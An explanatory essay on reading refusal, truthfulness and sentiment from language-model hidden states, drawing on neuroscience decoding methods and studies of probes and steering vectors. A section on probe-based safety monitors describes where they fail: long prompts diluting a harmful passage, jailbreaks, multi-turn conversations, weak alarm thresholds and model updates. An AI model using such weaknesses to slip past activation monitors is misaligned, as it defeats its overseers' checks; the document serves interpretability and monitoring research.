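# Can refusal be read as one variable? What neural population coding says about linear probes and steering vectors

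## Reading one quantity from many units

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model may also refuse because the request leaves out something it needs or because the task is beyond it. It may also mistakenly refuse a request it should have answered, which researchers call over-refusal. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a neural network does from its internal activity, want to know whether these refusals have anything in common inside the model. Neuroscientists have long asked a similar question about when the activity of many separate cells amounts to a single quantity.

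Researchers can make a model refuse even harmless prompts by adding one fixed vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activity. This suggests that a single internal variable controls refusal. Yet Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, point out that models refuse for different reasons, across different subjects and in different styles. A vector that causes refusal on every prompt does not settle whether refusal is one variable or several. Pressing the brake pedal stops a car whether the driver has seen a red light or a child, even though those are different reasons to stop.

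*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers can learn from neuroscience's methods and past mistakes. In both fields, examining units one at a time often fails to explain what the whole system computes. The comparison is limited because an experimenter samples a tiny fraction of a brain's cells, while a model's developer can read and change every number in the model. But the basic logic of getting one quantity from many units is the same, and it is easiest to see in an arm movement.

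### Tuning and the population vector

The motor cortex is a region of the brain's surface that helps control voluntary movement. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, trained four monkeys to move a handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lights around it, 45 degrees apart, and recorded single neurons as they did so. Of the 323 cells active in the task, 241 changed their firing in an orderly way with the direction of the movement. Each fired most for one direction, its preferred direction, and less and less as the movement turned away from it. This dependence of a cell's firing on a variable is the cell's tuning. For about three quarters of the tuned cells a cosine described it:

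rate = baseline + k × cos(movement direction − preferred direction)

where k sets how strongly the cell responds. The equation is a small encoder, a model that predicts the units' activity from the variable. A decoder goes the other way and estimates the variable from the activity.

A cosine is a broad curve, and the team rarely found cells active for only one of the eight directions. A cell that prefers 90 degrees fires equally at 45 and at 135, so its rate alone cannot distinguish those two movements. If the motor cortex specifies a direction at all, it has to use a population code, in which many units jointly carry the quantity and none suffices alone.

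Georgopoulos and collaborators developed the population vector to recover the direction. The method represents each cell as an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow is as long as the cell's change in firing from baseline, and it is reversed if the cell fires below baseline. The direction of the arrows' sum is the estimate.

In a hypothetical example, four neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each changes its firing rate by 10 times the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the direction of movement. The arm moves at 30 degrees.

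| Preferred direction | Change in rate | Arrow (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 × cos 30° = 8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° | 10 × cos 60° = 5 | (0, 5) |
| 180° | 10 × cos 150° = −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 270° | 10 × cos 240° = −5 | (0, 5) |
| Sum | | (17.32, 10) |

An arrow that goes 17.32 across and 10 up points at exactly 30 degrees, although no neuron in the set prefers 30 degrees.

The cricket has almost this arrangement. Dayan and Abbott's textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* describes four cricket neurons that signal the direction of a slow air current, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. These cells have almost no baseline firing, so they cannot signal wind from the opposite direction by firing less. The cricket therefore needs two opposed cells for each axis, four in all, whereas two cells with baseline firing would be enough. In simulations matched to the recorded cells,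 the population vector's estimate of wind direction is off by around 6 degrees.

Monkeys have many more cells and a messier arrangement. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, combined 475 tuned cells from two monkeys reaching in three dimensions. The population vector lay on average 14.6 degrees from the true movement, and in one example it pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the arm moved. Dropping cells at random had little effect on accuracy until fewer than about 150 remained. The choice of arrow length mattered more. With raw firing rates the average error was 34.1 degrees, and subtracting each cell's mean rate cut it to 16.1. The team did not record the cells simultaneously but combined them afterwards, so they never observed the whole population during a single reach.

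### When the preferred directions are uneven

The 1988 paper proves that the population vector points in exactly the right direction if each cell's tuning is symmetrical around its preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly through space, and each cell's baseline and response strength are unrelated to its preferred direction. The result fails if the preferred directions are spread unevenly, even when the other conditions hold.

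Suppose an experimenter has only three neurons, preferring 0, 45 and 90 degrees, with the same cosine tuning as before, and the arm moves at 0 degrees. Their rates change by 10, 7.07 and 0, so their arrows are (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 0). The arrows sum to (15, 5), which points at about 18 degrees.

There is no noise in this example and every cell does just what its tuning predicts. The trouble is that the 45-degree cell contributes an upward component and the sample has no cell at −45 degrees to cancel it. More of the same data would not help either, since a thousand copies of each neuron would still give 18 degrees. Dayan and Abbott define the bias of an estimate as its average over repeated trials minus the true value, and this is pure bias. Real recordings show the effect. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* the population vector was the weakest of the decoders compared, partly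 because cells preferring horizontal and vertical directions are over-represented there. (Most of those cells also respond to two opposite directions, so that their arrows cancel.)

In 1994 Salinas and Abbott published a remedy, the optimal linear estimator. Instead of adding arrows, it looks for the movement that would best account for the observed rates. In the version that *Decoding arm speed during reaching* sets out, B is a table with one row per neuron holding its preferred direction as an arrow of length 1, r is the list of rate changes, and d is the unknown movement. The encoder is then r = Bd plus noise, and the least-squares solution is

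d = (B′B)⁻¹B′r

where B′ is B with its rows and columns swapped. The last part, B′r, is just the population vector. The estimator therefore takes the population vector and undoes a distortion, which B′B describes. For the three neurons,

B′B = [1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5] and its inverse is [0.75, −0.25; −0.25, 0.75].

The off-diagonal 0.5 in B′B is the fraction of the horizontal component that leaks into the vertical. Applying the inverse of B′B to (15, 5) gives a horizontal component of 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 5 = 10 and a vertical component of −0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5 = 0. The estimate is now (10, 0), or 0 degrees, with no bias. For the evenly spaced set of four, B′B only doubles the arrow's length, so the two methods give the same direction.

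*The Effects of Depth Cues and Vestibular Translation Signals*, a study of macaque neurons tuned to the direction of self-motion, uses a fuller form that computes the weights from both the overlap between the neurons' tuning curves and each neuron's variability. These weights minimise the total squared error, which is variance plus squared bias, so a little of the earlier bias can return in exchange for a less variable estimate.

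The three cells carried the direction accurately, and the 18-degree error came from the decoder. In the corrected decoder, the arrow for the 0-degree neuron now points at about −18 degrees, because a decoder's weights have to cancel other units' contributions as well as pick up the signal.

### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which typically contains thousands of numbers. These numbers correspond to the firing rates in the examples above.

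A linear probe is a linear decoder fitted to hidden states. To fit one, researchers run prompts labelled, say, harmful or harmless through the model and look for one weight per entry of the hidden state, such that the weighted sum is high for one class and low for the other. The simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) scores every token, averages the scores over the prompt and compares the result with a threshold. This takes little extra compute, because the model computes its hidden states anyway.

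The difference in means is the average hidden state of one class minus the average of the other, so it needs no fitting. Joad and colleagues estimate refusal directions this way from 32 prompts per class. Used as a decoder, it loosely resembles the population vector because it weights each unit in proportion to how much its average value differs between the classes. A fitted probe is roughly closer to the optimal linear estimator, since it can also correct for overlap between units.

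Steering and ablation change the activity instead of reading it. To steer, a researcher adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. If x is the hidden state, r a direction of length 1 and α a strength, the new state is x + αr. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the state that lies along it, which leaves x − (x·r)r, where x·r is the length of that part. In a toy model with two numbers, x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), steering with strength 5 gives (8, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Neuroscientists also use "ablation" for removing cells or a whole region, likewise to see what the system does without them.

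### Four claims

"The model represents refusal" can mean several things, and a result that supports one of them may leave the others untouched. Four claims need separating:

- The variable can be read from the activity.
- The population carries it.
- The system uses it.
- It is one variable.

Accurate decoding on new examples is evidence that a variable can be read, but of little more. Many neuroscience researchers have treated decodable information as strong evidence of representation. *Decoding the Brain* calls this inference the decoder's dictum and rejects it, arguing that successful decoding shows only that the information is latent in the activity. A good enough decoder could tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs using cells in the retina, but few people would say the retina represents cats.

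To show that a population carries a variable, an experimenter has to rule out other variables that usually change with it. In an example from *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022), an animal is less certain how a striped pattern is tilted when the contrast is low, so cells that follow contrast will appear to follow uncertainty. If the cells reflect uncertainty itself, their activity should still change with it when contrast stays fixed. Similarly, if a probe for harmful requests is trained on harmful prompts that all concern weapons and harmless ones that all concern cooking, it may have found the topic instead. Encoders can help separate such variables because they can include both and show what each adds. A decoder that reads from thousands of units also does not show that thousands of units matter. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*,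 report that when researchers average over random subsets of neurons, information seems to climb steadily with the size of the group, even where a small and highly informative subset holds nearly all of it.

The claim that a network uses a quantity is causal, so the evidence has to come from interventions. Steering shows that activity of a certain kind can produce the behaviour, while ablation bears more directly on whether the behaviour ordinarily depends on it. Neither is conclusive, since a large added vector may put the model in a state that no prompt would ever produce, and ablation may leave the network a second route to the same output. Joad and colleagues say they use both to test whether their directions are relevant, "rather than to establish causal mediation". Research on the motor cortex also suggests that a readable quantity may not be one the network uses. The population vector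 points in the direction of the reach before the arm moves, yet *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* disputes, in its title, that tuning is the best account of those cells. On the rival view, direction is just as readable, but each state of the population gives rise to the next, and the tuning is largely a by-product of activity that generates the movement.

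A natural way to test the claim that refusal is one variable is to fit a decoder in one context and score it in another. For example, a decoder fitted to refusals of dangerous requests could be tested on requests that are merely unclear. If it fails, the two kinds of refusal probably do not share a common readout, or at least not the one it found. A pass is harder to interpret. Refusals tend to use similar words, so a probe placed just before the reply might pick up the coming apology, which the different reasons for refusing would share even if they had nothing else in common. The direction of causation matters here because, as *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* points out, a decoded value may be a cause of the activity, as a sound is, or an effect of it, as a movement is. A refusal probe might find either the harm in the prompt, which comes before the hidden state,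 or the refusal, which comes after it.

Neuroscientists have their own names for these distinctions. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) both use the criteria of sensitivity, specificity, functionality and invariance, which correspond fairly closely to reading, carrying, using and being one variable. The first paper adds that these criteria come in degrees.

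### Why it matters for a safety monitor

Probes already work as monitors. The results of Kramár and colleagues informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that lets a probe stop a live request before the next token. On inputs like those in the training set, such a monitor needs little more than the claim about reading. If the score separates attacks from ordinary requests, it matters little what the model does with the variable.

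But Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over the tokens of a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring token instead helped, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and conversations with several turns remained only partly solved.

A probe that ranks examples well may still work poorly as an alarm. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms. To see how this is possible, suppose every positive case scored above 92% of the negatives but below the other 8%. The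 AUROC would be 0.92, but an alarm that only the top 5% of negatives could trigger would miss every positive. In the same tests, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave nearly twice that.

Models also change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the geometry of the model version it was trained on, and that most evaluations test it on that same version.

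The other three claims matter because they help predict which changes would make a monitor fail. A probe that responds to the topic of weapons will raise false alarms on history essays and miss an attack on an unfamiliar subject. If the model does not use the variable, further training could change either the probe's score or the model's behaviour without changing the other. A developer who uses a probe fitted to refusals of dangerous requests to count over-refusals is assuming that refusal is one variable.

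## Why a decoder's weights do not show where a signal is

The largest weights in a working decoder do not necessarily mark the units that carry the variable. Brain researchers who decode recordings from electrodes and scanners have often assumed that they do, and have read the weights as a map. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a surgeon who plans an operation from such a map and cuts in the wrong place.

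Their simplest example has two measurement channels, such as two electrodes. The first records the signal of interest s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second records only the distractor, so x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ − x₂ = s. The best decoder therefore has weights of 1 and −1, which are equally large, even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

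A decoder's weights are its filter, here (1, −1). The pattern, here (1, 0), is how strongly and with which sign the variable appears in each channel. The filter depends on the heartbeat as much as on the signal, because it has to cancel the heartbeat to extract the signal.

The same thing can happen across time. A decoder that detects the brain's response to a flash may put a large weight on activity just before the flash, because subtracting that baseline makes the response stand out. Someone who read the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the flash.

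### A signal-free channel with twice the weight

The useless-looking channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes of trial have the means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Channel 2 averages zero in both, so nobody could tell the classes apart from channel 2 alone. Within each class, the trials scatter around the mean with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

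The numbers 1.02 and 0.15 are the variances of the two channels. The −0.30 means that when noise pushes channel 1 up, channel 2 tends to go down.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best possible classifier is the Fisher discriminant, also known as linear discriminant analysis. Its filter is

w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference in means, here (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

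Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]

and w = (0.45, 0.90)/0.063, which is about (7.1, 14.3). Only the ratio matters, and it is 1 to 2.

The 2 arises because the best guess at the noise in channel 1 is −0.30/0.15 = −2 times the value of channel 2. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels the part of the noise that is predictable from channel 2, so the variance falls from 1.02 to 1.02 − 0.30²/0.15 = 0.42. The class means stay 3 apart because channel 2 has the same mean in both classes. The separation between the classes therefore rises from 3/√1.02, or about 3.0, standard deviations with channel 1 alone to 3/√0.42, or about 4.6, with both channels. If the classes are equally common, a threshold halfway between their means misclassifies about 7% of trials with channel 1 alone and 1% with both.

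So the decoder would perform worse without its weight on channel 2. With different noise, a channel that carries a strong signal could get a weight near zero or a weight with the wrong sign.

### Turning a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues give a way back from the filter to the pattern. For a decoder with one output, ŝ = w′x, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data, both classes together. Dividing by the variance of the output only changes the scale, so in practice it is enough to multiply the filter by the data covariance.

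The proof is short. Measure everything from its average, and write the data as the pattern times the decoder's output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with that output:

x = aŝ + ε

The covariance of x with ŝ is then a × Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is w′x, it also equals Σₓw. Setting the two expressions equal gives the formula. Each entry of the pattern therefore measures how much one channel varies together with the decoder's output.

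For the Fisher discriminant, this conversion returns the difference in means. The covariance of all the data consists of the scatter within the classes and the spread between them, so that Σₓ = Σ + pqδδ′, where p and q are the shares of the two classes. Putting in w = Σ⁻¹δ gives

Σₓw = δ + pqδ(δ′Σ⁻¹δ) = (1 + pqδ′Σ⁻¹δ)δ

The bracket is a positive number, so the result points in the direction of δ. In the example, with equal classes, Σₓ is [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15], and multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which correctly has a zero for channel 2.

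Comparing the class averages channel by channel gives the same pattern without fitting a decoder. Of the two tools from the previous section, a fitted probe is a filter, while a steering vector made from a difference in means is a pattern. This is one reason the best probe may not be the best direction for steering.

The algebra needs a linear decoder and a Σ that has an inverse. Equal covariances and Gaussian classes matter only for the claim that the Fisher filter is the best one. A more practical limit is that the pattern describes the decoder's output, which may not be quite the variable the researcher had in mind. Researchers often fit probes with a penalty on large weights, which helps when examples are few. Under a very strong squared penalty, the filter in the example shrinks towards (1, 0), and the conversion then gives (3.27, −0.30). Channel 2 appears in the pattern again because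 the output is now channel 1 with all its noise, and channel 2 varies with that noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how well a decoder does on new data before interpreting its pattern.

The conversion cannot separate variables that rise and fall together, either, such as harm and topic in a badly chosen set of prompts.

How much the distinction matters in practice depends on the noise. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in which the signal made up 10% of the recording, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. An ordinary fitted filter correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern, and penalties on the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76. Converting the filters to patterns raised every correlation to at least 0.96. Across 100 simulated datasets, the filters all consistently put large weights on one corner of the grid where only the distractor was present, so those misleading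 weights would have passed a significance test.

One of these penalties sets many weights to exactly zero, but the weights that remain do not reliably show which units matter. A filter may use only a few channels to extract a signal that is present in many, and it may need many channels to extract a signal that is confined to one.

### What follows about causes

A pattern is a small encoder. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) showed that the causal conclusions a researcher can draw from encoders and decoders depend on whether the variable is a stimulus, which comes before the activity, or a response, which comes after it.

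Their rules use two tests. The first is whether a unit's activity, considered on its own, varies with the variable. The second is whether the best possible decoder would get worse if it lost that unit but kept all the others.

| Varies with the variable? | Needed by the best decoder? | If the variable is a stimulus | If the variable is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The unit is an effect of it | Inconclusive |
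| Yes | No | The unit is only an indirect effect | The unit is not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps in reading other units | Not a cause, but helps in reading other units |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor a help | Neither a cause nor a help |

Stimuli are the easier case because the experimenter can choose them at random, so anything that then varies with the stimulus must be an effect of it. If a decoder beats chance, the stimulus affects at least one of the units, but the decoder's weights do not show which. The decoder needs the heartbeat channel even though the stimulus does not affect it. And if a stimulus drives unit A, which drives unit B, the decoder may not need B even though the stimulus affects it, because A already contains everything that B could add.

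Responses are harder to interpret because a unit can vary with a response without helping to cause it. For example, if unit A drives both a movement and unit B, then B varies with the movement but does not contribute to it. Even a unit that passes both tests may play no part in causing the response, since an unrecorded cell could be driving both the unit and the response.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to electrical recordings from the scalps of 17 men who had been told either to rest or to plan a reach. They separated the recordings into six sources in the brain. All six varied with the instruction, so they were all effects of it. Only two were needed for decoding, one over the sensorimotor cortex and one over the visual cortex. The other four, including sources in regions linked to attention, could therefore only be indirect effects.

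That last step treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none, so more data could overturn its conclusion. The rules also assume that no two causal routes cancel exactly, and "direct" means direct only among the measured units.

The same vector can thus support different conclusions depending on how the researcher sorted the examples. If the researcher sorted them by stimulus, comparing prompts chosen as harmful with prompts chosen as harmless, the difference in hidden states is an effect of something about the prompts, possibly their topic rather than their harmfulness. If the researcher sorted them by response, comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, the difference only identifies possible causes of refusal, even if its direction is nearly the same.

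### Is decodability evidence of representation?

A researcher who ignores the weights may still want to draw a conclusion from the decoder's success. *Decoding the Brain* rejects the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it", but there is a reasonable argument for that inference. A neuron, like a linear decoder, computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If a weighted sum is enough to recover the variable, a downstream neuron could recover it too, so the information is in a form the brain could use.

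*Decoding the Brain* accepts that linear decoders are biologically plausible but still calls them "greedy" because they will exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one of its examples, Seymour and colleagues used brain scans to decode motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from the visual area MT, even though most cells in MT respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Decoding can also fail where the information is present. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from scans of regions in the macaque brain where single cells strongly signal it.

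These examples apply only partly to artificial networks. A scanner averages over many cells at each point, so its rankings of areas may reflect how well it samples each one. A researcher who can read every number in a hidden state does not have that problem. But a decoder with thousands of units available can still pick up almost any difference between two sets of examples, including differences that the rest of the network ignores.

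Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make a better case for decoding. They point out that researchers test decoders on data not used to fit them. A decoder with wrong assumptions does worse on the new data, so the usual error is to miss information that is there, not to find information that isn't. They also think the meaning of a success depends on what the new data are. For example, a linear decoder applied to retinal responses should tell cats from dogs in new recordings of the same pictures. It should fail on pictures of other cats and dogs, because the retina's responses to the two kinds of animal are too tangled for it to separate. Success on new animals would be evidence of a general difference between cats and dogs that a linear decoder can read, which the retina's responses lack.

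This answers part of the objection. "Decodable" covers everything from recognising two familiar pictures to recognising a category in unfamiliar surroundings, and the second is much better evidence than the first. But it is still only evidence that the information is available. Kriegeskorte and Douglas themselves say that calling information a representation also claims that other regions read it and that it affects behaviour.

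Behaviour is where the two papers come closest to agreeing. Kriegeskorte and Douglas allow that a decoder may count as a model of the brain's own computation if it predicts what the animal does, including its mistakes and reaction times. *Decoding the Brain* wants a little more than prediction, because a region can vary with behaviour merely by feeding the regions that control it. It looks more favourably on experiments that start from a psychological theory. In one kind, the theory is that people decide faster when the evidence is further from the borderline, and people did respond faster when their brain activity lay further from the decoder's boundary. (The designers of brain-computer interfaces can skip this whole dispute, since a decoder that moves a cursor well has done its job.)

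### Finer than the mouse can see

A mouse's visual cortex can carry far more information than the mouse uses. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once while mice looked at images tilted at different angles. Individual neurons responded differently each time the same image appeared, but a weighted sum of about 20,000 neurons could distinguish 45 degrees from 46 on 95% of test trials. The team estimated that the smallest decodable difference was 0.35 degrees in the primary visual cortex and 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas.

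In another laboratory's behavioural tests, mice could only tell angles apart when they differed by about 29 degrees, a threshold more than 80 times coarser than the decoder's. Stringer and colleagues also found that variation in visual cortex activity did not explain variation in the animals' choices during a task. They conclude that performance is limited by whatever reads the visual cortex, not by noise within it.

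Several other recent studies found a closer match between the precision of neurons and that of behaviour, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021). Marius Pachitariu, one of the project's leaders, suspects that those studies recorded too few neurons to see the finer differences. The stimulus probably matters as well. Sriram, Li and colleagues tested mice with stimuli at the threshold of perception in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (2019). The stimuli produced only sparse and unreliable responses in the primary visual cortex, so there may be much less unused precision to find in such cases.

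The result is also easy to overstate. The mouse's visual cortex does represent orientation, so the decoder was right about the variable and misleading only about how finely the animal uses it. The mouse's failure to report a one-degree difference doesn't prove that its brain discards that information, which might serve as a first step in some other computation. The Transmitter's *The visual system's lingering mystery* describes a clearer example of unused content. Researchers can decode from the primary visual cortex which eye an image came through, but people cannot accurately report it.

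The brain may use a cruder decoder than the best one. The same essay describes an experiment in which mice had to detect a striped pattern. A plain average over the neurons matched the animals' behaviour more closely than a decoder with a fitted weight for each neuron, and experiments that used light to change the activity supported this. *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on a stimulus detection* (Bounds and Adesnik, 2025) used light to activate chosen cells in the mouse's primary visual cortex. As the title indicates, a group's contribution to detection depends on its influence over the network, which a decoder's weights do not measure.

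Readout can also change while the code stays the same. In 2008, researchers trained monkeys to make coarse judgements of depth, then inactivated area MT, which made the monkeys significantly worse at the task. After monkeys had trained on a finer depth task, inactivating MT no longer harmed their coarse judgements. The tuning of MT cells had not observably changed, so a decoder fitted there should have worked about as well before and after the training.

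## Truthfulness and sentiment: the best probe is not the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found in all three that the direction that detects a concept best is not the one that changes it best. Researchers often assume the two directions are the same when they take a steering vector from a probe.

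Earlier studies compared one trained probe with the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker measured a range of directions between the two, so they could see where in that range probing and steering each work best.

### From the filter to the difference in means

Every direction in the range comes from one formula:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

As before, δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ reduces the effect of the covariance. At λ = 0, the formula gives the Fisher discriminant. When λ is very large, the direction approaches that of the difference in means.

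Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry of the hidden state. In the two-channel example from the last section, τ is (1.02 + 0.15)/2 = 0.585. The direction is the filter (1, 2) at λ = 0, (1, 0.41) at λ = τ, and (1, 0.05) at λ = 10τ, which is almost the pattern (1, 0).

In the toy example, λ = 0 gives the best probe. But a real hidden state has thousands of entries, and Sadeghi and Becker had fewer labelled examples than that. Their estimate of Σ therefore had no inverse, so they could not compute the true Fisher discriminant.

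The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Activations were read at the last token of each text, from one layer a little before the middle of each model. The truthfulness texts were the 817 TruthfulQA questions, each followed by an answer labelled true or false. The sentiment texts were 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. About half of each dataset was used to compute the directions and the rest to test them.

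### Pushing equally hard

A hard enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a comparison of steering directions needs a fair measure of strength. Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect on unrelated text. They ran 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia through the model with and without the push, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The budget was whatever a modest push along the difference in means produced, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and the concept. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

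For truthfulness, the steering effect was the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model read the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

These measures are approximate. A push can widen the margin between two answers without changing which one the model gives, and two pushes that disturb Wikipedia sentences equally may not disturb the test questions equally. The budget's size seems to matter less. When Sadeghi and Becker checked their results at budgets from a quarter to four times the original, the best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond at every budget.

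### Where each works best

Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference in means. Steering was strongest at much larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ.

| Concept | Model | Best probe's AUROC | Steering at λ = τ, relative to the difference in means | The same, with matched texts |
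|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

The best probe and the best steering direction differ most clearly for truthfulness, where the direction near the best probe steered 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. No other direction in the range steered clearly better than the difference in means.

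The split is weaker for sentiment. The best probes, which for LLaMA and Qwen lay at 3τ, steered about as well as the difference in means. Directions further along steered better than both, beating the difference in means by 27 to 56% on reviews that Sadeghi and Becker had not used to choose the directions.

Part of that advantage came from a mismatch between the texts. The sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the push acted on a prompt containing only the first 24. Sadeghi and Becker ran a control in which the probe and the push used the same form of text. In all six combinations, the best steering direction was still closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. But the extra gain for sentiment disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The matched figures for sentiment in the table also make the probes look worse than they are, because the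 best probe had moved to a larger λ (as far as 32τ in LLaMA).

Gemma's 130% for truthfulness is the one case where the direction near the best probe clearly beat the difference in means, mainly because the matched prompt left out an instruction, which cut the effect of the difference in means by about two thirds. An intermediate direction, between 3τ and 10τ, still steered best. The order of the two optima therefore held in every test, although the difference in means does not always beat a probe.

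To check whether the result depended on the layer, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths, using a coarser set of six directions. The order held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the difference in means did not steer at all. Their criterion was fairly lenient, since it allowed the ranges of near-best directions to overlap as long as the steering range reached further. However, the ranges did not overlap in 55 of the 59 cases.

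Rotating the hidden state towards a direction, instead of adding the direction to it, gave the same order in the four cases where the rotation could reach the same side effect. These results cover only two concepts and three fairly small models, with one direction at a time. A third concept, steering towards "I don't know", gave a less clear split.

The strangest result is that Gemma's difference-in-means direction steers both truthfulness and sentiment, even though it is nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

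### Three vectors

The pattern and the filter cannot explain this by themselves, because neither describes how the rest of the network responds to steering. Describing that response requires a third vector.

Let y be the output of interest, such as the log-odds of a positive word. The later layers compute y from the hidden state x, and for small changes their computation is nearly linear. Let g be the list of weights in that linear approximation, so that each entry says how much y changes when one entry of x changes slightly. In calculus, g is the gradient of y. Adding a small push of strength α along a direction r then changes the output by

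change in y ≈ α(g·r)

The effect is proportional to the overlap between the push and g. The formula doesn't include δ, how the classes differ, or Σ, how the noise is spread, so these matter only if training has made the later layers sensitive to them.

In the two-channel example, the pattern is (1, 0), and a push of length 1 along the filter is (0.45, 0.89). Only 45% of the filter push lies along the class difference, and the rest goes into channel 2. Which push works better depends on the later reader:

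| Weights of the later reader, g | Effect of a unit push along the pattern | Effect of a unit push along the filter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2.24 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.89 |

A reader that uses only channel 1 responds more to a push along the pattern than to one along the filter. If the later layers have learned the best filter, (1, 2), the best probe is also the better push. The two pushes have equal effect when the reader's weight on channel 2 is about 0.62 times its weight on channel 1. If the reader is (1, −1), the filter push moves the output the wrong way, even though the filter is the most accurate probe for these data.

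The last row matters most for interpreting experiments. In it, the reader does not use the channel that differs between the classes, so pushing along the pattern has no effect. Pushing along the filter works well, but only through a channel that carries no information about the class. A researcher who saw only the behaviour might wrongly conclude that the filter had found where the model represents the variable and that the pattern was irrelevant. Steering tests how the later reader responds, so it tests the pattern only to the extent that the reader uses it.

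(The 45% also depends on units. If channel 2 used a scale on which its numbers were ten times larger, the same filter would be (1, 0.2), and 98% of a unit push along it would lie along the class difference. This is a good reason for comparing pushes at a fixed side effect instead of a fixed length.)

Sadeghi and Becker tested the simplest version of this account, in which g points along the difference in means. The predicted effect of a push is then its overlap with the difference in means, multiplied by the maximum strength the budget allows. Near the probe end of the range, the overlap was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the difference in means. For truthfulness in LLaMA, this predicts 38% of the effect of the difference in means at λ = τ and 74% at 10τ. The measured values were 21% and 74%.

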